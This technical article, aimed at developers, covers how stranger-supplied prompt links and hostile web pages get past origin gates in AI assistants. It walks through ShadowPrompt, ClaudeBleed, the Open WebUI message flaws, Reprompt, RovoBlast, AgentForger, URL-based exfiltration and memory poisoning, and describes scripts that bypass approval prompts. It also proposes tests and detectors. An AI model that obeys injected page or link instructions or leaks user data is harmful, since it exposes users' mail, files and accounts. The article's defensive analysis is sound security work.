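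Users often miss an attack even when they are warned. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. With a fixed notice, 8.6 percent noticed a risk. A persistent reminder raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 percent. The alert worked best when people could check the problem quickly. It raised the share from 6 to 40 percent in a cover letter task, but only from 9 to 15 percent in an email task. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more because it had shown them a warning.

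None of these studies tested a prefilled prompt from a link, and the results may not carry over. Ana sees such a prompt now and then, while a programmer may answer dozens of permission requests in an afternoon. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Many who rejected a plan probably wanted a better one and weren't worried about safety, but they must at least have looked at the plan.

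Of the 200 malicious prompts in the earlier comparison, 50 ran automatically under the auto-run gate and 150 waited in the input box. If 40 percent of people pressed Enter, as in Yan's study, about 110 prompts would run with all tools instead of 80. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, about 180 would, and the tool gate's result would be the same at either rate.

### "Always allow"

Users who tire of approval prompts look for ways to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, the approval prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code's users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

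As in llama-server, an "always" that Ana chose for her own requests can also apply to a stranger's prompt. Claude Desktop avoids this for folders by asking the user to confirm any working folder named in a link, even one they have trusted before. In a flagged chat, assistant.example could do the same for tools by ignoring every earlier "always" and leaving that button off the approval screen.

Asking users to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. Yan gave 35 other participants four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and let them choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. That rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked. But even counting the actions that those rules blocked, 60 percent went ahead, compared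 with 40 percent for people who had set no rules.

### Whether the question is worth asking

The best argument for asking the user to confirm is that it prevents silent execution, which Reprompt, SearchLeak, RovoBlast and AgentForger all relied on. The attacker then needs a second action from the victim, who can see the prompt before it runs if the confirmation box shows it accurately.

A confirmation can also protect a company better than it protects any one employee. Suppose an attacker sends the same link to 20 people, and each has a 13.6 percent chance of recognizing the prompt as an attack. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will recognize it is 1 − 0.864²⁰, or about 95 percent. At the 5 percent rate Anthropic measured late in a session, the chance is still 64 percent. This helps only if that person can easily report the link and someone acts on the report,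 so the panel should have a report button. It doesn't help when the attacker targets only one person.

The case against asking rests mainly on the approval figures. If most people answer "yes" without reading, the question delays every honest user, stops few attacks, and lets a company blame the victim for pressing Enter. It also can't protect Ana from a hostile page. Anthropic has largely accepted this argument for tool calls. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. A user who opens a Claude Code link may therefore decide only whether to press Enter before the automated check takes over.

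These objections apply more to frequent questions than to a single one when a link opens. Developers can ask fewer questions by blocking actions that a stranger's prompt should never need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that running commands in a sandbox, and asking for approval only outside it, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent. With such blocking, Ana would see one question about the prompt in a flagged chat at assistant.example, and perhaps one about a calendar entry. The assistant wouldn't ask whether it may email her files to an address from the link, because the server would block that.

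## How prompts get past an origin gate, and what limits the damage

The server at assistant.example withholds Ana's mail tool only in chats flagged `external`. If the gate wrongly classifies a stranger's prompt as hers, the chat isn't flagged and the assistant can use all her tools to follow the prompt. A stranger's instructions can also reach those tools even when the gate works correctly, for example when Ana asks for a summary of a hostile page.

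Each kind of failure breaks a different assumption:

| Assumption | How it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every outside prompt passes through the gate | Another route does the same job without a check | Two message types in Open WebUI |
| The signal shows who chose the prompt | Different senders produce the same signal | A link in a desktop mail program arrives as `none`, like a search |
| A trusted origin sends only trusted prompts | An outsider gets text or a script onto that origin | ShadowPrompt, an attack on Claude's Chrome extension |
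| A prompt that Ana started is safe to carry out | The model reads hostile text while doing what she asked | A web page with hidden instructions |

### A second path without the check

Open WebUI's chat page accepts messages from other browser windows, which lets a surrounding page pass it a prompt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2695* (2026) describes a flaw in how versions before 0.9.6 handled three types of message:

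- `input:prompt:submit` supplies a prompt and sends it to the model. When this message came from another site, Open WebUI first showed a dialog headed "Confirm Prompt from Embed".
- `input:prompt` puts text in the input box.
- `action:submit` sends whatever is in the input box.

The developers added a confirmation dialog for prompts from other sites, but only `input:prompt:submit` triggered it. A hostile page could send `input:prompt` and then `action:submit` to run the prompt without confirmation.

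In the demonstration, a victim logged in to Open WebUI clicks anywhere on the attacker's page. The page opens Open WebUI in a new window, waits for it to load and sends the two messages. Open WebUI then starts a chat and submits the attacker's prompt under the victim's login, so the model can use tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Checking the Sec-Fetch-Site header wouldn't have helped, because the request that opened the window contained no prompt.

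MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-54007*, classifies the flaw as an origin validation error and scores it 7.1 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0. It counts the victim's click as passive interaction.

Administrators can fix the flaw by upgrading to version 0.9.6. OSV's entry attributes the flaw to the lack of a strict list of permitted origins for these messages. Developers of other assistants can add such a list, but they should also put the check in the function that sends a prompt to the model, since every route has to call that function. If the check is in the code for each message type, someone who adds a new type has to remember to copy the check.

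The page must also track where the text in the input box came from. Suppose assistant.example prefills prompts from untrusted sources without submitting them, but accepts an `action:submit` message from any site. An attacker's page could open a prompt link in a new window and then send that message to submit the prompt. Together, the two features amount to auto-run, even though each looks harmless in the inventory.

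### ShadowPrompt and the list of trusted origins

Claude's Chrome extension can navigate, read pages and act on websites for its user. To support a demonstration for new users, the extension accepted a message called `onboarding_task` and passed the prompt it contained to Claude. The extension checked the sender's origin against the pattern `*.claude.ai`, so a page on any subdomain of claude.ai could send this message.

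In a report that The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, Koi Security showed how any website could exploit this:

1. The subdomain a-cdn.claude.ai hosted CAPTCHA puzzles, which websites use to tell people from bots. Another company, Arkose Labs, wrote them. By trying earlier version numbers in a puzzle's address, the researcher found an old version that was still online.
2. The old version accepted messages from any site and displayed text from them as HTML. An attacker could therefore use a message to run a script on a-cdn.claude.ai, which is a form of cross-site scripting (XSS).
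3. The attacker's page loaded the puzzle in an invisible frame and sent it such a message.
4. The script sent the extension an `onboarding_task` message. The extension saw an origin that matched its pattern and gave the prompt to Claude as the user's request.

The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. In a demonstration, Koi Security stole a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

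Anthropic received the report on 26 December 2025 and released a fix on 15 January 2026 that made the extension accept these messages only from exactly `https://claude.ai`. Anthropic closed the report, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed to the flaw in the puzzle. Arkose Labs fixed that flaw on 19 February.

The wildcard failed because it trusted pages that nobody had reviewed for this purpose. To make it safe, Anthropic's developers would have had to secure every file on every subdomain, including old files from an outside company. A gate that auto-runs prompts from `same-site` links has a similar flaw. The developers of assistant.example should list each trusted origin in full and put other companies' code on a separate registrable domain.

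### The right origin but the wrong script

An exact origin check can still fail, because the origin identifies the page a message came from but not the script that sent it. In May 2026, LayerX published an attack called ClaudeBleed, in which another browser extension ran its own script on claude.ai and sent `onboarding_task` messages from there. The origin was correct, so Claude's extension accepted them. LayerX used this to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email and copy code from a private repository.

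Claude asked for confirmation before some of these actions, but LayerX's script got past the questions by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed". When Claude still refused, the script changed the page Claude was looking at. For instance, it renamed a "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it. Approval should therefore come from a control that page scripts can't operate, and should apply to one specific action.

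Anthropic responded by adding an approval step, which LayerX bypassed by opening a separate side panel in a mode that doesn't require approval. Anthropic also stopped outside pages from supplying their own prompts and limited them to nine fixed tasks. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security could still start those tasks with a forged click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. The extension didn't check `isTrusted`, a value that browsers set to false when a script generated the click. The Hacker News confirmed that the flaw was still in version 1.0.80, the latest release at the time.

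Limiting callers to fixed tasks was still an improvement. An attacker could make Claude read mail but couldn't tell it where to send the contents, and in the default mode the user had to approve the reading first. Similarly, assistant.example's own buttons could send a task number instead of a prompt. A fixed task can still expose the assistant to hostile text, though. If the task is to read Ana's latest email, that email may be from an attacker.

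The same weakness has appeared in other products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes research by Forever Security on five products, including Claude's extension, in which the browser's AI accepts commands from one trusted web page. An extension with two common permissions could inject its own code into that page. It could then control the AI agent in every product except Chrome, where it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings for the other three products are based on Forever Security's own account.

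All these attacks except ShadowPrompt require a malicious extension in the victim's browser, which is harder to arrange than a click on a link. Such an extension can do harm without the assistant, but the assistant gives it access to other sites and sometimes to the computer. Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that a logged-in web session does not by itself show that the user authorized a command.

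### Shared chats and redirects

An attacker can get past the gate without an extension if the assistant lets strangers publish text on its own origin. When Ana clicks a prompt link in a shared chat on assistant.example, the request is `same-origin`. The developers can avoid this by displaying shared chats on a different registrable domain, which makes the request `cross-site`.

A shared chat can also contain a script. Open WebUI displays some content in frames that are supposed to isolate it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2760* (2026) explains that a user could edit the saved chat history to add a frame whose scripts ran with the page's own origin, even if an administrator had turned that option off. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-vjm7-m4xh-7wrc*, the attack also worked through links to shared chats.

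Version 0.11.0 of Open WebUI stopped almost all of its preview frames from sharing the page's origin by default. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87995* reports that the developers missed one, which displayed programs running in the built-in terminal. An attacker could use it to take over an account until version 0.11.1 fixed it. A team that repairs one frame should therefore look for all the others, just as it would look for every route to the model.

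XSS on the assistant's origin defeats the gate flag proposed earlier. The injected script can post a message to the chat endpoint without a prompt id, and the server will treat it as if Ana had typed it. A separate approval window on another origin may still protect her, provided the script can't click in it.

Even harmless content can expose the user's session if the page handles it carelessly. DevGuard's *GHSA-rffm-9q57-q649* (2026) describes charts in Open WebUI chats that could make a viewer's browser send GET requests to any address the attacker chose. If the address was on Open WebUI's own origin, the chart could also read the reply. This is another reason never to run a prompt in response to a GET request.

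A redirect can make a stranger's link look trusted too. Suppose `/continue?to=` shows a short notice, after which a script opens the address in `to`. An attacker puts a whole prompt link in that parameter:

1. Ana clicks the attacker's link to `/continue`. The request is `cross-site`, but the gate sees no `q` parameter and does nothing.
2. The script opens the address in `to`, which has the prompt in its own `q`. This request is `same-origin`, because a page on assistant.example started it, and the prompt runs.

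If the server sent the redirect instead, the browser would keep the `cross-site` value. The developers can make that change, or stop `/continue` from forwarding any address that contains a prompt. They could also stop auto-running prompts from `same-origin` page requests. Users would lose very little, because the assistant's own buttons can start a task without opening a prompt link.

### A permitted prompt that reads a hostile page

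None of these repairs help when Ana starts the prompt herself. Suppose she types "Summarize the reviews on shop.example" on Monday and again on Tuesday. In between, someone posts a review that contains instructions for AI assistants. Both prompts come from Ana's keyboard, with the same words and the same session, so the gate checks the same evidence each time. It has to allow both or refuse both, although only Tuesday's is dangerous.

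A better signal of the prompt's origin wouldn't change this, because the prompt really did come from Ana. The gate decides before the assistant fetches the reviews, so its decision can't depend on what they contain. This limit is inherent in any check on who started a prompt.

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent that had access to a company's internal documents and a web search tool. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post, and hidden instructions in the post told it to look up a secret in the documents and put that secret in a web address. The agent used the search tool both to read the post and to send the secret out, so removing a separate "send" tool would have made no difference.

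The model may not distinguish instructions on the page from the user's instructions. *The Framing Gap* (2026) explains that language models don't natively separate instructions from data, so text from a web page can work as a command. In its tests, a confidentiality rule that forbade revealing a secret "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9 percent to zero. Leaks rose to 48.8 percent when the rule listed specific forbidden behaviors without the general phrase. A dedicated detector caught every reworded attack in the tests and raised no false alarms.

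A detector can still stop some hostile pages that get past the gate, because it can examine the reviews after the assistant fetches them, which the gate cannot. But a perfect score on one set of attacks doesn't show that the detector would catch new ones, particularly if attackers can test their wording against it.

### How a memory carries the attack forward

If the assistant saves text from a hostile page to its memory, the attack can outlast the chat. When Ana types a question in a new chat next week, the gate correctly identifies the prompt as hers. The assistant then loads the memory, and the saved text influences the answer without Ana following a new link or revisiting the page.

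The earlier rule against saving memories from restricted chats doesn't help here, because Ana started this chat and it isn't flagged. Fixing the gate later doesn't remove the memory either.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes a version that needs no hidden instructions. A user visits a fake bank site, where the agent reads a false phone number. The agent might recognize the site as fake at the time but later remember only the number. When the user asks for the bank's phone number, the agent could give the false one.

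Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't carry out that bank attack, but they found that some agents mix information from different sites. They had visited test pages where a fictional Alice named animals she liked. Near the end of the tests, Perplexity's Comet listed seven of these animals when asked, citing past conversations and pages.

The developers of assistant.example could store the source of each memory and show it whenever the assistant uses that memory. Ana might then notice that her bank's phone number came from an unfamiliar address. The developers could also require her approval before the assistant saves anything from a chat in which it has read a web page. Neither measure guarantees that she will catch a false memory, but both give her evidence that the model might otherwise lose.

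### Chrome's agent origin sets

If an agent follows hostile instructions, the damage depends partly on which sites it can use. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that limits Gemini to the sites a task needs. One of Parker's examples is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. With invented site names, the process works like this:

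1. Ana asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The planning model proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the task. It doesn't see any untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly.
3. The function puts recipes.example in the read-only set and shop.example in the read-writable set. The agent can read both but can click and type only on shop.example.
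4. Chrome withholds content from other origins. If the recipe page contains an advertisement in a frame from ads.example, the model doesn't see it.
5. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action against Ana's stated goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page's raw content, and can reject the action.
6. If the planner wants to open a site outside the sets, a version of the critic first checks whether the site is relevant. It also checks when a page tries to move to a new origin by itself.

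Suppose a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open Ana's webmail. The mail site isn't in either set and has nothing to do with groceries, so the critic should reject the request. Even if the planning model tries to follow the comment, it can't read her mail.

The sets don't help if the hostile instructions involve only sites the task already uses. The same comment could tell the agent to buy an expensive brand, because shop.example is already writable. Chrome tries to get Ana's permission before a purchase, but she would have to notice that the item is wrong. And if her task involves both webmail and a hostile site, the agent may be able to copy data from one to the other.

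The gating function and the critic compare the agent's actions with the user's goal, but when a stranger's prompt gets past the origin gate, the stranger has written that goal. If the prompt asks for a summary of Ana's mail, her mail site is relevant by definition. Origin sets therefore protect much better against hostile pages than against prompts from the wrong person.

The design also depends on judging relevance well. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it's unclear how Chrome does this or how well the judgment resists malicious input. Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so the separation in the third step was still only a goal.

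### What seven browsers allowed

Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. An agent that can read pages on both sites may carry data between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browsers in January and February 2026 to see when this could happen. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

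The researchers built simple pages with a different fact about Alice in each part. One page said that Alice liked cats, and a frame inside it said that she liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked about the page, it had read the frame. They tested frames from the same origin and from a different one, and used similar questions to check whether agents read other tabs, hidden text and passwords.

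They also asked each agent to type into a form, first directly and then by telling it to do whatever the page said. When an agent refused or failed, they tried at least three more times in new chats. They counted a single success as enough, so the results show what an agent did at least once, but not how often it did so.

| Browser and agent | Read a frame from another origin | Typed in a form when the user asked | Typed when the page said to | Used chat history across tabs |
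|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | no | no | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | with permission | with permission | yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | yes | no | no |
| Edge with Copilot | no | no | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | yes, except passwords | no | yes |

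Four configurations could both read a frame from another origin and type in a form, which is enough to move data between sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. A user asked the agent to summarize a page that contained instructions to include the frame's content and type the summary into a form. The form then automatically sent the summary to the attacker's server.

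The attack also worked in reverse, with instructions in the frame stealing text from the surrounding page. This version is more worrying because a hostile advertisement could use it against the site displaying the ad. The first version is harder to use because sensitive sites usually refuse to load inside another site's frame.

Claude, Gemini and Comet refused the simple instructions on the page. One refusal cited security rules against following instructions in web content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try more sophisticated attacks, so a "no" in the fourth column is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI declined their report on Atlas because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack.

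The "no" entries for Firefox are stronger evidence, because its design limits what the agent can receive. When the user clicks a button to summarize a page, Firefox sends the chatbot a visible prompt containing the page's own text, without the frames. The chatbot therefore can't leak what the frames contain, and it has no tool for filling in forms. But Firefox users can't ask the chatbot to book a table or compare two tabs.

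Chrome's result fits Parker's description of the first version. Gemini read frames from another origin in tests less than two months after Parker described a design that would hide unrelated frames. The design may still have worked, because the question was about the page and Chrome may have classified the frame as relevant.

The study is ten months old and several of these products have changed, so the table is no longer a reliable guide to choosing a browser. The study's method is still useful because anyone with two domains can repeat it with harmless text. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which could run its own scripts on pages. They also recommend separating agents by origin and recording where information came from. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise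 recommends extending the same-origin policy to AI agents.

### Fetching only addresses that are already public

Developers could limit an assistant to a list of trusted sites to stop it from leaking data through the URLs it fetches, but a trusted site may forward the request elsewhere, as Bing did in SearchLeak. Lists also go out of date. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce, whose software allowed images from an expired domain. Researchers registered the domain and received customers' email addresses through it.

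OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that checks the whole address instead of the site:

1. A crawler collects addresses from the public web, without access to any user's chats or account.
2. When ChatGPT wants to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in that collection.
3. If it finds one, ChatGPT can fetch the page or image.
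4. If not, ChatGPT has to try another source, or the user sees a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation.

Suppose a hostile page contains instructions for ChatGPT to add the subject line of Ana's latest email to a web address on the attacker's site. The crawler has never encountered an address containing that subject line, so ChatGPT can't fetch it without her involvement. The rule doesn't depend on who wrote the instructions, so it also helps against a stranger's prompt.

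Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the rule a significant improvement but points out that data can still leak through the choice of address. Tenable had spelled out text this way with Bing's redirects. An attacker needs only 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, and with thousands of indexed pages could make each one stand for a whole word.

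Each visit to one of N pages can leak up to log₂ N bits of information, so k visits can leak up to k × log₂ N bits. With 4,096 pages, each visit can leak 12 bits. A random six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, so two visits would be enough to leak it. A long email would take hundreds of visits, which the company running the assistant could detect or block.

Rehberger suggests saving each page for a few minutes, or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. Either would interfere with a simple alphabet of one page per digit, since a code such as 774172 needs the page for 7 three times. But an attacker could prepare separate pages for each position in the code. Sixty pages would cover six positions with ten digits each, and the assistant would visit each page at most once, in any order. Limiting the total number of automatic visits would therefore also help,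 though it would interrupt long research tasks.

According to Rehberger, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user's own message contains it. This is reasonable for an address Ana types, but if a stranger's prompt counts as her message, every address in it may also be treated as safe, including ones the crawler has never seen. The developers of assistant.example should not apply this rule to prompts that came from a link, except for the single page a summary button needs.

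The rule must also cover every part of the product that can fetch an address. Rehberger found that OpenAI's earlier protection was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, and warns that developers may not know they need to use the new protection. Lockdown Mode avoids the problem during browsing by reading only stored pages.

### The controls applied to five attacks

An origin set limits where an agent can read and act, and the public-URL rule limits what it can send in an address. The table shows how each would affect attacks on Ana, assuming it works as intended.

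| Attack that has passed the gate | Origin sets | Public-URL rule |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's prompt asks for her mail and puts it in a web address | Little help, because the prompt makes her mail relevant | Blocks a newly composed address, but a short secret can still leak |
| A comment on a recipe tells the agent to read her mail and do the same | Keep the agent out of her mail | Blocks a newly composed address, but a short secret can still leak |
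| A comment on a recipe changes what the agent buys | No help, because the shop is part of the task | No help |
| A web page plants a false phone number in memory | No help if the page is part of the task | No help |
| A web page tells the assistant to email a file through a connector | May help, because Chrome's design also checks tools outside the web | No help, because the assistant fetches no address |

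The connector attack matters most for assistant.example, which runs on a server and can't rely on Chrome to check its tools. Its developers could turn on the `external` flag whenever the assistant reads a web page during a chat, as well as when a stranger's prompt starts the chat. The server would then block the mail tool before the page's instructions could trigger it.

That would also block the email when Ana asks the assistant to summarize a page and send the summary to a colleague, unless she approved that one email, as in any other restricted chat.

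## Testing a gate and judging a fix

Suppose the developers of assistant.example have built their gate, adopted both policies from the earlier comparison, and deleted `/welcome`. A link's prompt now runs automatically only if it arrives as `none`, and every chat that starts from a link or a partner's page gets the `external` flag. The developers need to test whether the gate works on every route in their inventory.

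### A marker prompt and a dummy tool

The test prompt has to be harmless even when the gate fails. In a test copy of the assistant, the developers add a dummy tool called `record_marker`, which writes a word, the time and the chat number to a log and does nothing else. They class it as privileged, so the server should treat it like the mail tool. The test prompt asks the assistant to call `record_marker` with a word such as "teapot-17". Each test uses a different word so that the developers can tell which link caused a call, even if a scheduled task makes the call hours later.

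An empty log might only mean that the dummy tool is broken, so a tester first types the marker prompt into an ordinary chat and into the extension's search box. Both calls should appear in the log. As a third control, an approved partner's page sends the prompt. The prompt should run, but no new call should appear in the log.

### Forty tests in one browser

The grid pairs each of the six entry points with eight kinds of arrival. "Run" means the prompt runs by itself, "wait" means it waits for Enter, "ignore" means no prompt appears, and a dash means the combination can't occur. The server should block `record_marker` in every "run" and "wait" cell.

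| Arrival | `/?q=` | `/agents/new` | `assistant-app://` | Embedded chat | Extension | `/welcome` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address pasted into the address bar | run | wait | wait | – | – | ignore |
| Link in a desktop mail program | run | wait | wait | – | – | ignore |
| Another website | wait | wait | wait | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| help.assistant.example | wait | wait | wait | ignore | ignore | ignore |
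| Shared chat on assistant.example | wait | wait | wait | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Another website, then a server redirect on assistant.example | wait | wait | wait | – | – | ignore |
| Another website, then a script redirect on assistant.example | wait | wait | wait | – | – | ignore |
| Another website, using an assistant tab it has already opened | wait | wait | wait | ignore | ignore | ignore |

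Eight of the 48 cells are empty, which leaves 40 tests: 2 "run", 22 "wait" and 16 "ignore". The "run" in the mail program's row is a weakness the developers knowingly accepted.

In the 24 cells where a prompt reaches the chat, the tester checks the log three times: after the first message, after a second message in which Ana types only "Thanks", and after a scheduled task has run. The tester has to approve the schedule, because the gate would otherwise block it too. These 72 checks, plus 16 for the "ignore" cells, make 88 per browser, or 264 across Chrome, Firefox and Safari. Three controls in each browser bring the total to 273, and testing on phones would add more.

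A script can do most of the testing, but it has to click real links on a page from another domain. If it opens each address directly, the browser will probably send `Sec-Fetch-Site: none`, and every test will repeat the first row. The server should log the header's value so that the tester can notice this.

Testing the last row takes more than entering a new address in the open tab. Open WebUI's flaw appeared only when a page sent two message types one after the other, so the tester should try every message type alone and in ordered pairs. With three types, that makes three single messages and six pairs. At least one browser should also have visited the assistant before the gate was released, because its cache may still hold the old script, which would bypass the gate.

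### Instructions that wait for the second message

According to Oasis Security, the link used in PromptFiction, the attack on Claude Desktop, contained an instruction to add a "remote debugging" connection to any code file Claude wrote later. The instruction had no effect until the user asked for a small script, and Claude put the connection at the top. The permission prompt for writing the file looked normal because the user had requested the file.

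A tester who checked only whether tools were blocked would miss this, because the user had approved the tool that did the damage. So in one of the second-message tests, Ana should ask for a `record_marker` call with the word "kettle" and approve it. The log should then contain "kettle" and nothing from the link.

### Why a refusal is not a pass

If the model declines the marker prompt, the log stays empty whether the gate works or not. In Reprompt, Copilot refused a plain request from Varonis but obeyed a reworded one, so a tester who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a pass.

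Repeating the same prompt a few times can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally. If the model obeys once in 20 tries on average, ten tests will all end in refusal about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It would take 59 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the model obey at least once, and those tests would cover only that wording.

The developers can instead replace the model in the test with a short program that requests `record_marker` regardless of the prompt. The server's log should then show a request and a refusal, and the dummy tool's log should show no call. If the server's log shows no request, the test is inconclusive. A few runs with the real model are still worthwhile, because the model may find another tool that does the same job.

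Outside researchers usually can't replace the model, but a clear error message can give them similar evidence. When Koi Security retested Claude's Chrome extension on 18 January 2026, its demonstration failed because the extension rejected the page with an "Untrusted origin" error. The error ties the failure to the new check rather than to the model's caution.

### How long the repairs took

Most of the dates below come from the researchers' timelines. Red Hot Cyber (2026) gives both dates for Reprompt, and Windows Central (2026) gives the same patch date. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* (2026) places the SearchLeak patch in early June.

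| Case | Reported | Fixed | Days | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForger | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 | OpenAI removed the URL parameter |
| ShadowPrompt | 26 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 20 | The extension accepts only `https://claude.ai` |
| ChatGPT's `q` | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 87 | Limits on auto-submit based on Sec-Fetch-Site; improved address check |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 | Not described |
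| RovoBlast | 4 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 246 | Links no longer auto-run; method not described |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 | Not described |
| SearchLeak | Not given | Early June 2026 | Unknown | Not described |
| PromptFiction | Not given | Version 1.1.2321, no date given | Unknown | Links prefill instead of auto-running |
| Open WebUI's messages | Not given | Version 0.9.6, no date given | Unknown | Not described in the advisory |

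ChatGPT's row would show 15 days if Tenable hadn't found the problem still there on 6 May, after the first fix had reached everyone. An announcement that a rollout is complete is therefore a reason to retest. RovoBlast's 246 days include 63 before anyone triaged the report, according to loacker, who also confirmed that the final fix worked.

The number of days a company takes to fix a flaw is a poor measure of how seriously it took the problem, because some flaws are harder to fix. OpenAI could fix AgentForger by deleting a parameter that probably had few legitimate users. But deleting ChatGPT's `q` parameter would have broken address-bar searches, so OpenAI needed a rule to distinguish those searches from strangers' links. In SecurityBuzz's *PromptFiction Turns Claude Feature Into Attack Vector*, a security executive praised Anthropic for moving quickly on PromptFiction but acknowledged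 that the time from report to patch wasn't public.

### What the dates leave out

The date of a fix rarely shows whether the vendor closed the entry point or only stopped the demonstrated attack. When Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, it already had the CoSnitch report, which described a second parameter that made Copilot run the prompt in `q` automatically. Microsoft patched CoSnitch seven months later. Unless something else blocked such links in the meantime, an outsider could still use one to start a prompt in Copilot Personal after the first patch.

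AgentForger raises a similar question about whether prompts can still switch off approvals. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reports only that OpenAI removed the parameter. If prompts can still switch off approvals, any new way of starting the builder will be just as dangerous.

Rovo is the clearest case of a fix customers could overestimate. PromptArmor (2026) told Atlassian on 23 May about an attack that used an uploaded document instead of a link. In the published example (The Hacker News, 2026), a user uploads the document and asks Rovo to organize Jira tickets. Rovo gathers internal data, adds it to the attacker's web address and opens that address. PromptArmor found this still worked on 5 August, four weeks after the link fix. It also worked with Rovo's web search turned off, because Rovo opened the address with a separate function. Nobody else had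 reproduced the finding about web search when The Hacker News reported it, and it is unconfirmed whether the document attack still worked after 5 August.

How quickly a fix reaches users also depends on where the software runs. A change on the vendor's servers can protect everyone at once, but someone with an old copy of Claude Desktop still has the version that auto-runs links. Open WebUI's administrators have to install the new version too, but they can read what changed because the source code is public.

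### Finding suspicious links

A mail filter has to examine more than the link's domain. For Copilot search links, Varonis recommends checking the `q` parameter for encoded text, HTML tags and instructions to put data in an image's address. Every prompt link encodes its spaces and punctuation, so the filter has to decode the text before checking it. Length alone is a weak signal, because Firefox's menu can send long passages of legitimate text.

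Microsoft's queries for memory poisoning require a listed assistant, a `q` or `prompt` parameter and a keyword. Applied to six attack links that researchers printed, they would find one:

| Published link | Listed host | Parameter checked | Keyword present | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable's ChatGPT example | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reprompt | yes | yes | no | no |
| CoSnitch | yes | yes | no | no |
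| SearchLeak | no | yes | no | no |
| RovoBlast | no | no | yes | no |
| AgentForger | yes | no | no | no |

Adding hosts and parameters from an inventory is easier than choosing better keywords, because an attacker can reword the prompt and broad rules produce many false alarms. In the invented traffic from the earlier comparison, 200 of 100,000 prompts are malicious. A rule that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 160 true alarms and 998 false ones, so about six in seven alarms would be false. Such a rule is more useful for choosing which chats to examine than for blocking links.

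### Logging what happens after the first prompt

In RovoBlast, nothing marked the session as having started from an outside link, and Varonis notes that the agent's work left an audit trail resembling normal research. The developers of assistant.example can avoid this gap by recording each prompt's route, Sec-Fetch-Site value, length and gate flag, and ideally the Referer's origin when there is one. Because searches are Ana's own words, the full text of each prompt needs stricter access controls and earlier deletion than the rest of the record.

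A log of only the first prompts would miss the later instructions in Reprompt, which came from the attacker's server, and in AgentForger, which came by email. The log therefore has to cover the whole chat, including each tool request, the server's decision and every address the assistant fetched. It should also keep a copy of the fetched content, at least for flagged chats, because an attacker's server can show an investigator a different page later.

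Searching outgoing addresses for passwords isn't enough either. CoSnitch had Copilot convert the stolen text to base64, which encodes it as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that looks for the word "password" won't find it in the encoded text without decoding that text first.

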